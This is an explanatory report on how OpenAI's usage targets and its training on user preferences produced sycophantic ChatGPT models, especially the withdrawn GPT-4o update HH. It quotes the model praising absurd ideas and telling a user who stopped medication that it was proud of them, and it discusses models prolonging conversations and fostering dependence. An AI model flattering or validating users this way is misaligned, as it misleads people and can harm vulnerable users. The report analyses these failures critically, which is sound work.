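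A few days after the launch, Alex Heath of the technology news site The Verge interviewed Turley for *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* and asked him about the comparison with social media. Turley said that social-media companies faced a conflict between what was good for business and what was right, but that OpenAI did not. He said ChatGPT was free, people who liked it could subscribe, and "there's no other angle there." When Heath read out messages from users who had lost their "only friend" in GPT-4o, Turley called such attachment an unintended side effect that OpenAI needed to study.

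His point about subscriptions soon became outdated. A subscriber pays the same $20 whether they open ChatGPT twice a month or twice a day, so OpenAI had little to gain from extra visits as long as people kept paying. That changed when it began showing advertisements to free users. When Heath had asked about advertising, Turley was careful not to rule it out, though he said part of ChatGPT's appeal was having "no other stakeholder in the middle."

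OpenAI can also point to reasons for people to come back more often that don't require flattery. Turley has attributed roughly a third of the improvement in retention to better models, a third to features such as search and personalization, and a third to routine product work, such as letting people use ChatGPT without logging in. Usage used to fall at weekends and in the summer, he said in an interview for BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), because people thought of ChatGPT as a tool for work. Search gave them a reason to open it on other days. However, Turley's "better models" include changes in personality as well as ability, so his breakdown doesn't show how much of the growth came from a more agreeable tone.

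OpenAI also sees wide use as part of its mission, which is why its spokeswoman told the Journal that consumer growth and research don't conflict. Friar says that more computing power leads to better models, which attract more users, and that the revenue from those users pays for more computing power. If she is right, revenue from user growth also funds the research that some employees fear this growth is displacing.

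OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement," according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Hannah Wong, its spokesperson, told them that the company was building ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals. The phrase "healthy engagement" implies that some engagement is unhealthy, and a count of daily users includes both kinds.

### The view of GPT-4o's defenders

Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, cried when he learned that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o. He says the model talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April, and he credits it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. "Getting rid of it is evil," he told the Journal, whose interviews with GPT-4o users were republished by To Vima. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in Cambridge, England, said that her AI persona, Jayce, made her feel understood and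 more confident. She feared that losing the model could lead some users to suicide.

Estrella and Lampret saw going back to GPT-4o as a sensible response to something that helped them. One user made this argument in a public question-and-answer session that Altman held on Reddit after GPT-5's release. According to the Journal text that Low reposted, the user asked Altman to take the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o "as a measure of success." OpenAI makes a similar case for counting return visits, but the user applied it to the relationships that Turley called a side effect.

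Others compare the alarm over GPT-4o to earlier claims that video games cause violence. They think critics are blaming a popular new product for problems that have other causes. OpenAI is more cautious, saying it is not yet clear how far chatbots cause mental illness or how many of the people affected would have become ill anyway.

GPT-4o's defenders also object to losing the choice to use it. In a livestream in late October 2025, questions about the model outnumbered all others. Altman acknowledged that it was harming some users, but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, which gave those adults about two weeks' notice. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o." Some OpenAI employees had similarly defended adults'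 freedom to choose during the argument over Replika.

OpenAI gave falling demand as its reason, since only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still talked to GPT-4o on a given day. But the company had also made the model hard to reach by requiring users to pay at least $20 a month and select it from a submenu for every new chat. If about 5% of users were paying, as in July 2025, roughly 2% of those who could use the model did so each day. That is still a small minority, though the Journal points out that 0.1% of ChatGPT's audience could be hundreds of thousands of people. At a dinner with reporters in August 2025, described in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Altman had already said that "a very small percentage" of users had such relationships with a model, and that he had felt no grief over GPT-4o.

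According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials privately gave another reason: they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. To a user like Lampret, this means OpenAI took away something that was helping her because it had hurt someone else.

First-hand accounts like Estrella's are good evidence that GPT-4o helped some people, and the critics can be right even if those accounts are true. But the accounts can't show how common such help was, because people who did badly with the model are less likely to sign a petition to save it, and those who died can't describe their experience. The strength of a user's attachment also doesn't show whether it is good for them. DT Next's text of Adler's essay mentions a 35-year-old man who killed himself after OpenAI shut down a ChatGPT persona that he called his "beloved." Adler presents the story as a warning about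 chatbots and mental health, but Lampret could cite it as a reason not to withdraw them abruptly.

Defenders and critics both think that GPT-4o's warmth brought people back, and the Journal's reporters trace its popularity and its dangers to the same capacity for emotional connection. OpenAI's public explanation of why users return has much less to do with warmth and cites examples such as help with lab results and difficult bosses.

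### The August post and the daily-user goal

The Times reported the 5% goal less than four months after OpenAI had promised in a post not to measure success by time spent. A goal for daily active users does not contradict the wording of that promise, because the same post said that OpenAI watches whether users return daily.

OpenAI's later statements don't contradict the goal either. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, which Simo published in January 2026, sets out the company's advertising principles. They repeat the claim about time in stronger terms, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. They don't mention daily users or return visits.

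The promise about time has since become less prominent. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), first published on 9 February, repeats the headings of the January principles, but the passage on long-term value is now about helping people discover products, and the sentence on time spent is missing. OpenAI may have left it out for brevity, since the page refers readers back to the earlier principles. In a March update to the page, OpenAI called the core principles unchanged but listed only independent answers, private conversations and user control. The same month, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company described a commitment to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." That wording is narrower than January's, because it would allow OpenAI to try to increase any time on site that it judged beneficial.

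Hitzig's essay makes OpenAI's published principles sound broader than they are. In the version printed by DT Next, she writes that the principles forbid optimizing engagement "solely to generate more advertising revenue," and she treats the reported pursuit of daily users as a sign that they are already weakening. The January principles mention only time spent, not engagement in general, so a company could follow them and still try to get users to return every day.

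Critics make a stronger case when they argue that setting a target for a figure is different from tracking it. A library might count its daily visitors as a rough guide to whether people like the books. If the city then demands 5% more daily visitors by December, the librarians could buy better books. They could also cut the loan period from three weeks to one, so that readers had to come in three times as often to renew. The count would rise, but it would no longer be much of a guide to whether people like the books.

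OpenAI could reply that companies routinely set targets for the figures they track, and that there are honest ways to gain daily users. One was to let people use ChatGPT without an account, which made it easier to access. Whether the target is objectionable therefore depends on what staff did to reach it, and readers can't tell that from the August post.

In the post, however, the main measure is whether people leave with what they came for, and OpenAI "also" looks at whether they come back. These measures can conflict. Someone who gets the help they need on Monday to prepare for a hard conversation with their boss, and doesn't need ChatGPT again until the following Monday, is a success by the main measure but is missing from the daily count for six days. Someone who has ChatGPT Agent summarize their inbox all week and never opens the app may also not count as a daily user, depending on how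 OpenAI defines activity. The October memo had goals besides daily users, so it may have included one for finished tasks, though these are much harder to count than visits.

The daily goal is less consistent with Turley's interviews than with the post. He told Lenny's Podcast that what mattered was whether people were still using ChatGPT after about three months, and told Heath that decisions driven by very near-term metrics usually "run a product into the ground." Two months later he circulated a goal with a deadline less than three months away. Anyone who first tried ChatGPT after the announcement could add to the daily count in December, before it was possible to know whether they would still be using it after three months.

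Five months after the memo, an interviewer on BG2Pod listed several figures Turley followed, including daily active users, and asked him to divide 100 points among them. Turley gave all 100 to long-term retention. He also said that OpenAI looked at weekly users in particular, and that there was no single figure it could optimize. The October goal may have been an emergency measure against a fast-growing competitor. Turley may also have seen it as a step toward long-term retention, since a person who uses ChatGPT every day in December is more likely to still be using it in March. A less charitable interpretation is that he chose retention because it was the figure he was proudest of and wanted to be judged by.

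OpenAI's promise not to hold people's attention can mean two things. If it means not keeping people in a conversation longer than they need, a daily-user target has no bearing on it, and the reminders to take a break are a real attempt to keep that promise. But the promise could also mean not becoming something people can't leave alone, and then the length of each visit hardly matters. A person who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every morning because they feel anxious without its reassurance spends very little time in it but counts toward the target every day.

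OpenAI's disclaimer about time spent addresses the plaintiffs' lawyers' complaint about prolonged conversations, but not Krueger's objection to training a chatbot to keep people coming back. OpenAI cites users' return visits as evidence of its success, and Friar has written approvingly of AI turning from a novelty into a habit. Estrella would probably defend the habit on the grounds that it keeps him alive.

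More careful wording would not resolve this, because people can mean what they write about usefulness and still choose a popular version of the product despite its flaws. OpenAI's staff faced that choice in April 2025, six months before the memo, when users in a trial returned more often to a version of GPT-4o that some colleagues distrusted.

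## Did usage figures decide which model was released in April 2025?

### Training on users' choices

OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers. ChatGPT showed a user two slightly different replies to a question side by side, and the user picked one. According to people involved in the work, whose account To Vima republished from the Wall Street Journal, researchers collected millions of these choices and trained the model to give more of the kind of answer people picked. In December 2025, Schechner, Jin and Hagey of the Journal reported that ChatGPT offered such pairs millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization," or LUPO.

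With that much data, training can pick up preferences too slight for a person to notice. Suppose users choose the more flattering of two answers 52% of the time. Someone reading a few hundred pairs would probably see no pattern. Over a million pairs, the two-point difference from 50% is about 40 times the standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Training that rewards whatever users pick will then steadily make the model more flattering.

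People sometimes prefer flattery to accuracy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, that used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. The researchers found that models trained to predict human preferences often rated a well-written answer confirming the mistake above an accurate one correcting it.

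According to the Journal, LUPO did little to improve GPT-4o's results on science or reasoning tests. But GPT-4o scored highly on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people choose. LUPO had trained the model for nearly the same task. One person told the Journal that the resulting rise in daily users was a "wow," and others credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. Some staff had warned about LUPO.

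The claim about daily users would be strongest if it came from a trial comparing people who had the new version with people who didn't, because ChatGPT's total number of users rose for other reasons in those years, including search and the image generator.

OpenAI was relying on users' preferences by the summer of 2024. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company said that users "tend to prefer" an August 2024 update to GPT-4o, based on experiments and feedback. It added that it would like to explain exactly how the answers had changed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem.

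The update of 27 March 2025, which staff called GG, was also popular. On the day of its release, it had reached second place on LM Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 (Willison, 2025). According to OpenAI's notes, it wrote cleaner code, handled complicated instructions better and had a better sense of what people meant. If LUPO did little for reasoning, those technical gains probably came from other parts of the training.

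### How OpenAI chose HH

For the next update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested those on some of ChatGPT's users. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

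The Model Behavior team then tried HH, and one member told the Times that it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI released HH anyway. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI writes that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" despite good test results. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users in the trial, and now calls that "the wrong call." This is the best evidence that user data decided the release, since the company had little reason to invent such an embarrassing explanation.

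There was a reasonable case for trusting the trial. A few experts may dislike a change that most people would welcome, and a company that let every vague objection stop an update would release very little. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, acknowledges that relying on impressions feels risky, because when a model seems slightly strange, it is easy to talk yourself into thinking that it is good or bad.

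However, the testers' objection to HH's over-the-top validation rested on more than taste, because sycophancy was against OpenAI's own rules in the Model Spec. Releasing a faulty model would also do more harm than waiting, since it would expose hundreds of millions of people to the model within two days, while waiting would have delayed some improvements.

In its post, OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it. But the Times reported that HH was one of a handful of candidates that had passed the earlier tests, so OpenAI could perhaps have released the runner-up and lost only a little popularity. If the other candidates had much the same training, though, the runner-up may have been almost as flattering.

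Neither account names the person who approved the release, though the Times reports that Turley was overseeing the update. Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief lists the approval process and the score a model needed for launch among its open questions.

### The complaints and the return to GG

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. In the release notes, it promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a model that was "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes." The quoted phrase may be a more favorable description of the habit that bothered the Model Behavior team, since guiding a conversation also prolongs it.

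Altman announced that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. By the next day he had also conceded that it "glazes too much," slang for flattering too much, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

Users soon began to bait the model. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT told them they might be closer to that than they realized. Other answers were more alarming. Georgetown Law's brief mentions a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

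These complaints don't prove that the A/B test mismeasured people's preferences. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, and people who post about a chatbot on social media are not typical of its users. Most users may have kept enjoying HH or not noticed a change. OpenAI has not published how many people returned during the few days that everyone had HH.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began returning to GG, first for free users and then for paying ones. OpenAI was therefore willing to withdraw a version that had done well with users once the embarrassment was public, even though it had released that version despite its own testers' concerns.

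GG was also sycophantic. On Sunday, 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG as well as HH, had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying." OpenAI described GG's responses as "more balanced," and they probably were more balanced than HH's. The Times reports that the company stayed with GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding.

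If that was the reason, OpenAI accepted a known flattery problem to keep a more capable model, and return visits need not have affected the decision. But popularity can't be ruled out as a motive, because the Times also reports that a series of updates early in 2025 had increased ChatGPT's usage.

The problem may have started even before GG. In March, Altman and other leaders received many odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI didn't release GG until March 27, so some of these people had probably been talking to an earlier version.

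OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives some idea of how much sycophancy remained after the rollback. It says that the company also changed the system prompt of the GPT-4o version it kept, but that such changes have less effect than further training. On a sycophancy test in which lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. The release notes list no further retraining of GPT-4o after April, so the GPT-4o tested was probably the version OpenAI kept, with a new system prompt. OpenAI gives no score for the version it withdrew, so we can't tell how much of the flattery the rollback removed.

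### Where the Times and OpenAI differ

The Times and OpenAI agree that good results with users outweighed staff members' doubts. They differ on what those results were and how clearly staff had expressed those doubts.

According to the Times, HH's users were more likely to return daily. OpenAI's post includes "usage patterns" in what its A/B tests measure, but reports only that the people who tried HH seemed to like it. "Usage patterns" could cover return visits, the number of messages or the length of a conversation. Interconnects says the tests measure "engagement time," a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's post.

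The Times is probably right that return visits increased. It had four sources for the claim, and Turley, who was overseeing the update, had been tracking since 2023 how often people came back. OpenAI did not mention the increase, but it did not deny it either. The Times doesn't say how large the increase was or how long the trial lasted. The increase could have been large and lasting enough to strongly tempt OpenAI to release the model, or so small and brief that it was mostly chance.

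The disagreement about the testers matters more for judging OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. By that account, the company overrode only vague concerns, but if the Model Behavior team had already set up a Slack channel about sycophancy, OpenAI overrode people who had correctly identified the fault.

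Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while," and the Slack channel may have been part of that discussion without anyone using the word in a formal test report. The team might also have described HH's flattery as a problem of tone, since tone was its responsibility. The Times mentions the channel before describing the release but doesn't say when the channel began. The dates of its first messages would show whether the people who approved HH could have read the warning beforehand.

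### Ratings in training and return rates in selection

The ratings OpenAI used in training affected how flattering HH, a version of the April update, became. OpenAI then compared the finished versions, and the results affected whether it released HH.

The flattery itself seems to have come mainly from user ratings. HH's training included an additional reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it thought that this signal, together with changes to memory and the use of fresher data, had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. On the Monday of the rollback, ChatGPT's teams met in an improvised war room to examine what had gone into HH. The Times reports that they similarly concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

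OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. The earlier business plan example shows how changes that are harmless alone can do damage together. The candid answer scored 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user liking, and the flattering answer scored 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose accuracy starts with 8 of 10 units of weight and liking has the other 2, and three teams each propose adding 2 units to liking. With any one of these changes, accuracy has 8 of 12 units and the candid answer still scores higher, 0.73 to 0.63, so each change would look harmless when tested alone. With all three, accuracy has 8 of 16 units and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

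Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's brief. The prompt may have made HH worse, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause, because OpenAI replaced it on Sunday night and still withdrew the model on Monday. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that prompting can't easily undo sycophancy once a model has learned it in training.

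April was also probably not the first time OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' ratings. In a second post about the episode, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently not used its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data this way before, after collecting it for years. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published on 29 April, describes such ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. The Journal's account of LUPO also suggests that users' preferences were an established part of training. GPT-4o had probably been trained on user feedback for some time, and HH was trained on it more heavily, which would help explain why GG was sycophantic too.

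OpenAI considered return rates later, when it compared the finished versions. Even if five versions differ only by accident, one will be slightly more flattering than the rest, and if flattery brings people back, that version has an advantage in the comparison.

But return rates may not have changed the outcome in April. Users also preferred HH's answers, so OpenAI would probably have chosen the same version without looking at how often they came back. Return rates would clearly have been decisive if users had rated another candidate more highly and OpenAI had still picked HH because people returned to it more, but neither the Times nor OpenAI describes this happening. The evidence supports the claim that user data as a whole decided the release, but doesn't show that daily returns in particular did.

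The agreement between these measures was also weaker evidence of HH's quality than it appeared. OpenAI had trained HH partly on thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings in the trial, so it learned little about the model's quality from the higher count. Return visits were a separate measure, but users who come back for praise raise both numbers.

This complicates OpenAI's proposed remedy. In its statement of 29 April, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." In August, it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback but did not explain how. Long-term satisfaction is hard to observe directly, and return visits are one of the few signs of it that a company can count for every user. If OpenAI uses return visits to measure satisfaction, a correction meant to reduce flattery could give more weight to a measure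 on which HH did well. Tracking returns over several months might help if people eventually tire of flattery, but the company would then have to wait months to evaluate each update.

### What an A/B test can miss

An A/B test detects a change in return visits much more easily than a change in a rare harm, such as conversations that reinforce a delusion. In a hypothetical test, OpenAI might give an old and a new version to 50,000 people each, then compare how many in each group return the next day and how many suffer the harm.

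| Invented result | Old version | New version | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who return the next day | 20,000 (40.0%) | 20,400 (40.8%) | 400 | 2.6 |
| People who suffer the rare harm | 35 (0.07%) | 50 (0.10%) | 15 | 1.6 |

For return visits, the standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, with n people in each group, is:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

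The standard error here is about 0.31 percentage points, so a gain of 0.8 points is 2.6 standard errors. For rare events, the standard error of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum. The counts here sum to 85, so the standard error is about 9.2, and 15 extra cases are 1.6 standard errors.

Analysts commonly treat a difference as real if it exceeds about two standard errors. If the versions were equal, chance would produce a gap in return visits at least this large about once in 100 trials, and a gap in harm at least this large about once in 10. A manager following this rule would report that the new version brought more people back and had no statistically significant effect on harm.

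In percentage terms, though, cases of harm rose by 43% and return visits by only 2%. If the same rates held for the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week that spring, the new version would harm 150,000 more of them than the old one.

A bigger trial would help. With about 75,000 people per version and the same rates, the difference in harm would reach two standard errors, but the trial could still miss it by chance. For an 80% probability of detecting it, OpenAI would need roughly 150,000 people per version. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's audience, but it means giving a possibly harmful model to three times as many people to find out whether it is harmful. Some harms, such as dependence, may take weeks to appear, and a trial long enough to detect them would expose people to the model for longer.

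This assumes that someone is counting the harm, but in the spring of 2025 the table's second row would have been blank. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material at the time, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

HH's flattery was easier to detect because it was common. Suppose a grader judged 10% of the old version's answers to be sycophantic and 20% of the new version's. With only 1,000 answers from each, that difference would be more than six standard errors. OpenAI could have caught it without a larger trial by measuring sycophancy, but it admits in its post that none of its tests before release did so. Its researchers were working on related issues, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users' views, but OpenAI had not yet made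 their work part of the release process.

Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The Times reports that OpenAI was already working on its own when it released HH, and hurried to finish the test afterward.

Measuring the behavior also helps when harms are rare. If flattery contributes to delusions in a small number of people, a company can count flattering answers in a modest sample instead of waiting for enough people to become ill. Counting these answers would not detect harms with other causes.

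### OpenAI's promise to block launches

Applied strictly, OpenAI's promise of 2 May to let concerns about personality block a launch could have stopped HH.

OpenAI released HH without measuring sycophancy, but it did measure it for GPT-5, just over three months later. It scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, so that training discouraged flattery directly. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the most recent GPT-4o.

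OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score and then reported that it was less sycophantic, which weakens these results. If the same kind of grader was used for training and testing, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the forms of flattery that the grader recognizes. The A/B figures are somewhat more convincing than the fixed test, because they come from real conversations. Shortly before GPT-5's release, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had not arranged for outsiders to verify its fixes.

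OpenAI also seems to have checked for sycophancy when it adjusted GPT-5's personality in August 2025. Futurism quotes the company's announcement that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy" compared with the previous version. That October, OpenAI published results from new tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for conversations about mental health. These tests address the gap the company had identified in May, when it wrote that its work on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the release process.

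OpenAI can keep the promise only if a bad test result stops a release, and there is much less evidence of that. In June 2025, it withdrew a new version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. This shows that the company monitored its models after release and could act without a public outcry. But it had already released that version, and the release notes don't connect the flags with personality.

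Some irritating habits still reached users. On 16 March 2026, less than two weeks after announcing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI updated the model to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing," such as "You'll never believe…". These phrases encourage people to keep talking, a tendency the Model Behavior team had also objected to in HH. Staff may not have noticed the phrases before the launch, or may have thought them too minor to delay it. OpenAI did correct them quickly and describe the change publicly, as it had promised after HH.

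The public rarely learns when OpenAI decides against a launch. One exception is a model it shelved in September 2026 after disappointing alignment tests. If staff rejected an update in 2025 because it flattered users, and engineers fixed it, the public would have seen only the improved version. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how often concerns about behavior had stopped or delayed an update, and whether those updates had done well with users.

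OpenAI did not promise to stop training on users' preferences, and Altman later asked for more of it. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Altman's code-red memo of December 2025 called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of leaderboards like LM Arena. Tangermann interprets this as a plan to increase engagement even if the models become more sycophantic. The quoted words don't establish this, and "better use" could include filtering out votes for flattery. But LM Arena also ranks models by which answer people prefer, and GG, which Altman had found too sycophantic, came second on it.

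## Was ChatGPT made warmer to win back users?

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter less than GPT-4o, and many users disliked the result. Over the following months the company made ChatGPT friendlier several times, and critics suspect it did so to raise its user numbers. The dates help test that suspicion, because a goal OpenAI set in October can't have caused what it did in August.

### The reaction to GPT-5

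GPT-5 became the default model on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describe its standard style as "clear, neutral, and adaptable" and list four optional personalities that launched the same day: a sarcastic Cynic, an emotionless Robot, a playful Nerd and a "warm and laid-back" Listener. Users who wanted a warmer chatbot could therefore choose the Listener from the start.

Users still protested. Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* quotes complaints about "the lobotomization of GPT-4o" and "psychological paternalism." GPT-5 had also replaced GPT-4o in the menu, so people who regarded the old model as a friend couldn't go back to it, and a setting called Listener was a poor substitute.

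OpenAI relented within a day, and on 8 August Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). He also said that OpenAI would consider how many people used GPT-4o when deciding how long to keep it.

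The speed of this reversal suggests OpenAI was reacting to complaints. One day into a gradual launch, it could see angry posts and any canceled subscriptions, but it couldn't know whether people would return less often over the following week or month.

Restoring GPT-4o for subscribers would also have been a poor way to raise the daily count. That summer, about 35 million of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were paying subscribers. If subscribers and free users both opened it four days a week on average, subscribers would have made up 20 million of 400 million daily users. Even if GPT-4o's return had led every subscriber to use ChatGPT daily, the total would have risen by only 15 million, or less than 4%. The decision makes more sense as a way to keep subscribers from canceling.

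The next change also applied to free users. On 15 August, OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer because people had found it "too reserved and professional." It gave small examples, such as "Good question," "Great start," or a brief mention of the user's circumstances. OpenAI distinguished this warmth from sycophancy, which it defined as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere," and its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

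The distinction between warmth and sycophancy is reasonable but hard to maintain. "Good question" is informative if ChatGPT reserves it for good questions, but it is mild flattery if ChatGPT opens with it regardless. OpenAI's definition of sycophancy excludes such flattery only because it is mild. OpenAI called warmth without sycophancy an ongoing research challenge.

### Altman's October promise

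On 14 October, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without mental health problems. He promised a new version within a few weeks, with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) links the post to feedback that ChatGPT had lost some of its charm.

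He also wrote that ChatGPT should sound very human, use a lot of emoji or act like a friend, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing" (slang for pushing usage as high as possible). The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* and the blog Global Nerdy, which reproduces most of the post, give the same wording.

Altman's promise that friendliness would depend on the user's wishes is easier to check than his denial about motives. The new version, released four weeks later, was warmer by default, so most of the people who got the extra warmth had not personally asked for it. Altman could answer that a slightly kinder default is far from acting like a friend, and that anyone could switch to a plainer style.

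The denial is harder to reconcile with the code orange announcement of the same month, in which Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to the 5% goal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't give the exact date of the announcement, so it may have come before or after Altman's post. If it came before, Altman was denying that OpenAI chased usage while his head of ChatGPT was asking employees to increase it. A company can want more daily users without being willing to change its chatbot's personality to get them, but Turley raised the usage goal and the model's failure to connect with users in the same message.

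Altman's post also blurred the difference between ChatGPT's everyday tone and its handling of people in distress. On 3 October, OpenAI had updated GPT-5 to better recognize signs of distress, calm the conversation and direct people to crisis services. A chatbot can be cheerful about a recipe and still decline to encourage a delusion, so OpenAI could have fixed the tone without relaxing any restrictions.

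In the meantime, OpenAI made its written rules on attachment stricter. On 27 October, it added a section to the Model Spec, "Respect real-world ties," that discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. The company wanted a chatbot that people would enjoy as they would a friend, but without the dependence that friendship can bring. It is unclear whether a model can manage that for hundreds of millions of people.

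### GPT-5.1 and the choice of personality

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) presents the model as a response to users, saying the company had "heard clearly" from them that AI should be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. GPT-5.1 Instant, the version most people used, was "warmer by default and more conversational." GPT-5.1 Thinking, which takes longer over hard questions, also got a more empathetic tone.

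The announcement shows old and new answers to the same messages. When a stressed user wanted relaxation tips, GPT-5 went almost straight to a list of exercises. GPT-5.1 began, "I've got you, Ron — that's totally normal," and mentioned how much Ron had going on lately before giving a similar list. The warmth came partly from these personal details.

Another user had spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting and wondered whether everyone thought they were an idiot. Both models were reassuring. GPT-5 also suggested dish soap for the stain and a spare top for the desk drawer. GPT-5.1 gave no practical tips and wrote that the others "probably respected that you powered through," though it had no information about them or how the meeting had gone. OpenAI chose this unsupported reassurance, which many friends would also offer, to show off the new tone.

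GPT-5.1 came with eight styles: Default, Friendly, Professional, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. Friendly and Efficient were new names for the old Listener and Robot styles. "One default clearly can't meet everyone's needs," Simo said, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI also began a trial that let some people set how warm or concise ChatGPT was and how often it used emojis. ChatGPT could offer to change these settings when someone asked for a particular tone. By 19 December, users could adjust warmth and enthusiasm separately.

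These options support Altman's claim that friendliness would be up to the user, because anyone who selects Friendly has asked for it. OpenAI could also provide useful evidence by publishing how many people choose each style and how many turn the warmth down. However, people who never open the settings get the default, so changing it affects overall use much more than adding a menu option does.

### The code red memo

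On 1 December, Altman told employees that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" (Fortune, 2025). In his code red memo, he called for a faster, more reliable chatbot that could answer a wider range of questions and adapt better to each user, according to Fox Business. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* adds that there would be daily calls and that some employees would temporarily change teams.

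Altman postponed other projects to free up staff. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) lists advertising, a larger shopping service and, to a lesser extent, agents. The Wall Street Journal also reported an eight-week pause for side projects such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Several of these projects were supposed to bring in money, so in the memo Altman put ChatGPT's quality and popularity ahead of short-term revenue. That may also have been good business, since advertising is worth more with a larger audience.

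In the Journal text that Low reposted, Altman's first priority was "better use of user signals", and his example was the top of LM Arena. This meant relying more on the kind of data that, through LUPO, had made GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. The Journal reports that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. The Journal identifies that benefit as higher daily use, but in the quoted parts of the memo Altman mentions only the leaderboard, not daily users.

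He also wanted ChatGPT to rely more on personalization. ChatGPT can use facts about a user and earlier conversations, and can mirror the person's tone. Some doctors and victims' advocates have suggested that personalization contributed to users' mental health problems. A chatbot with memory can build on a false belief that a user expressed in an earlier conversation.

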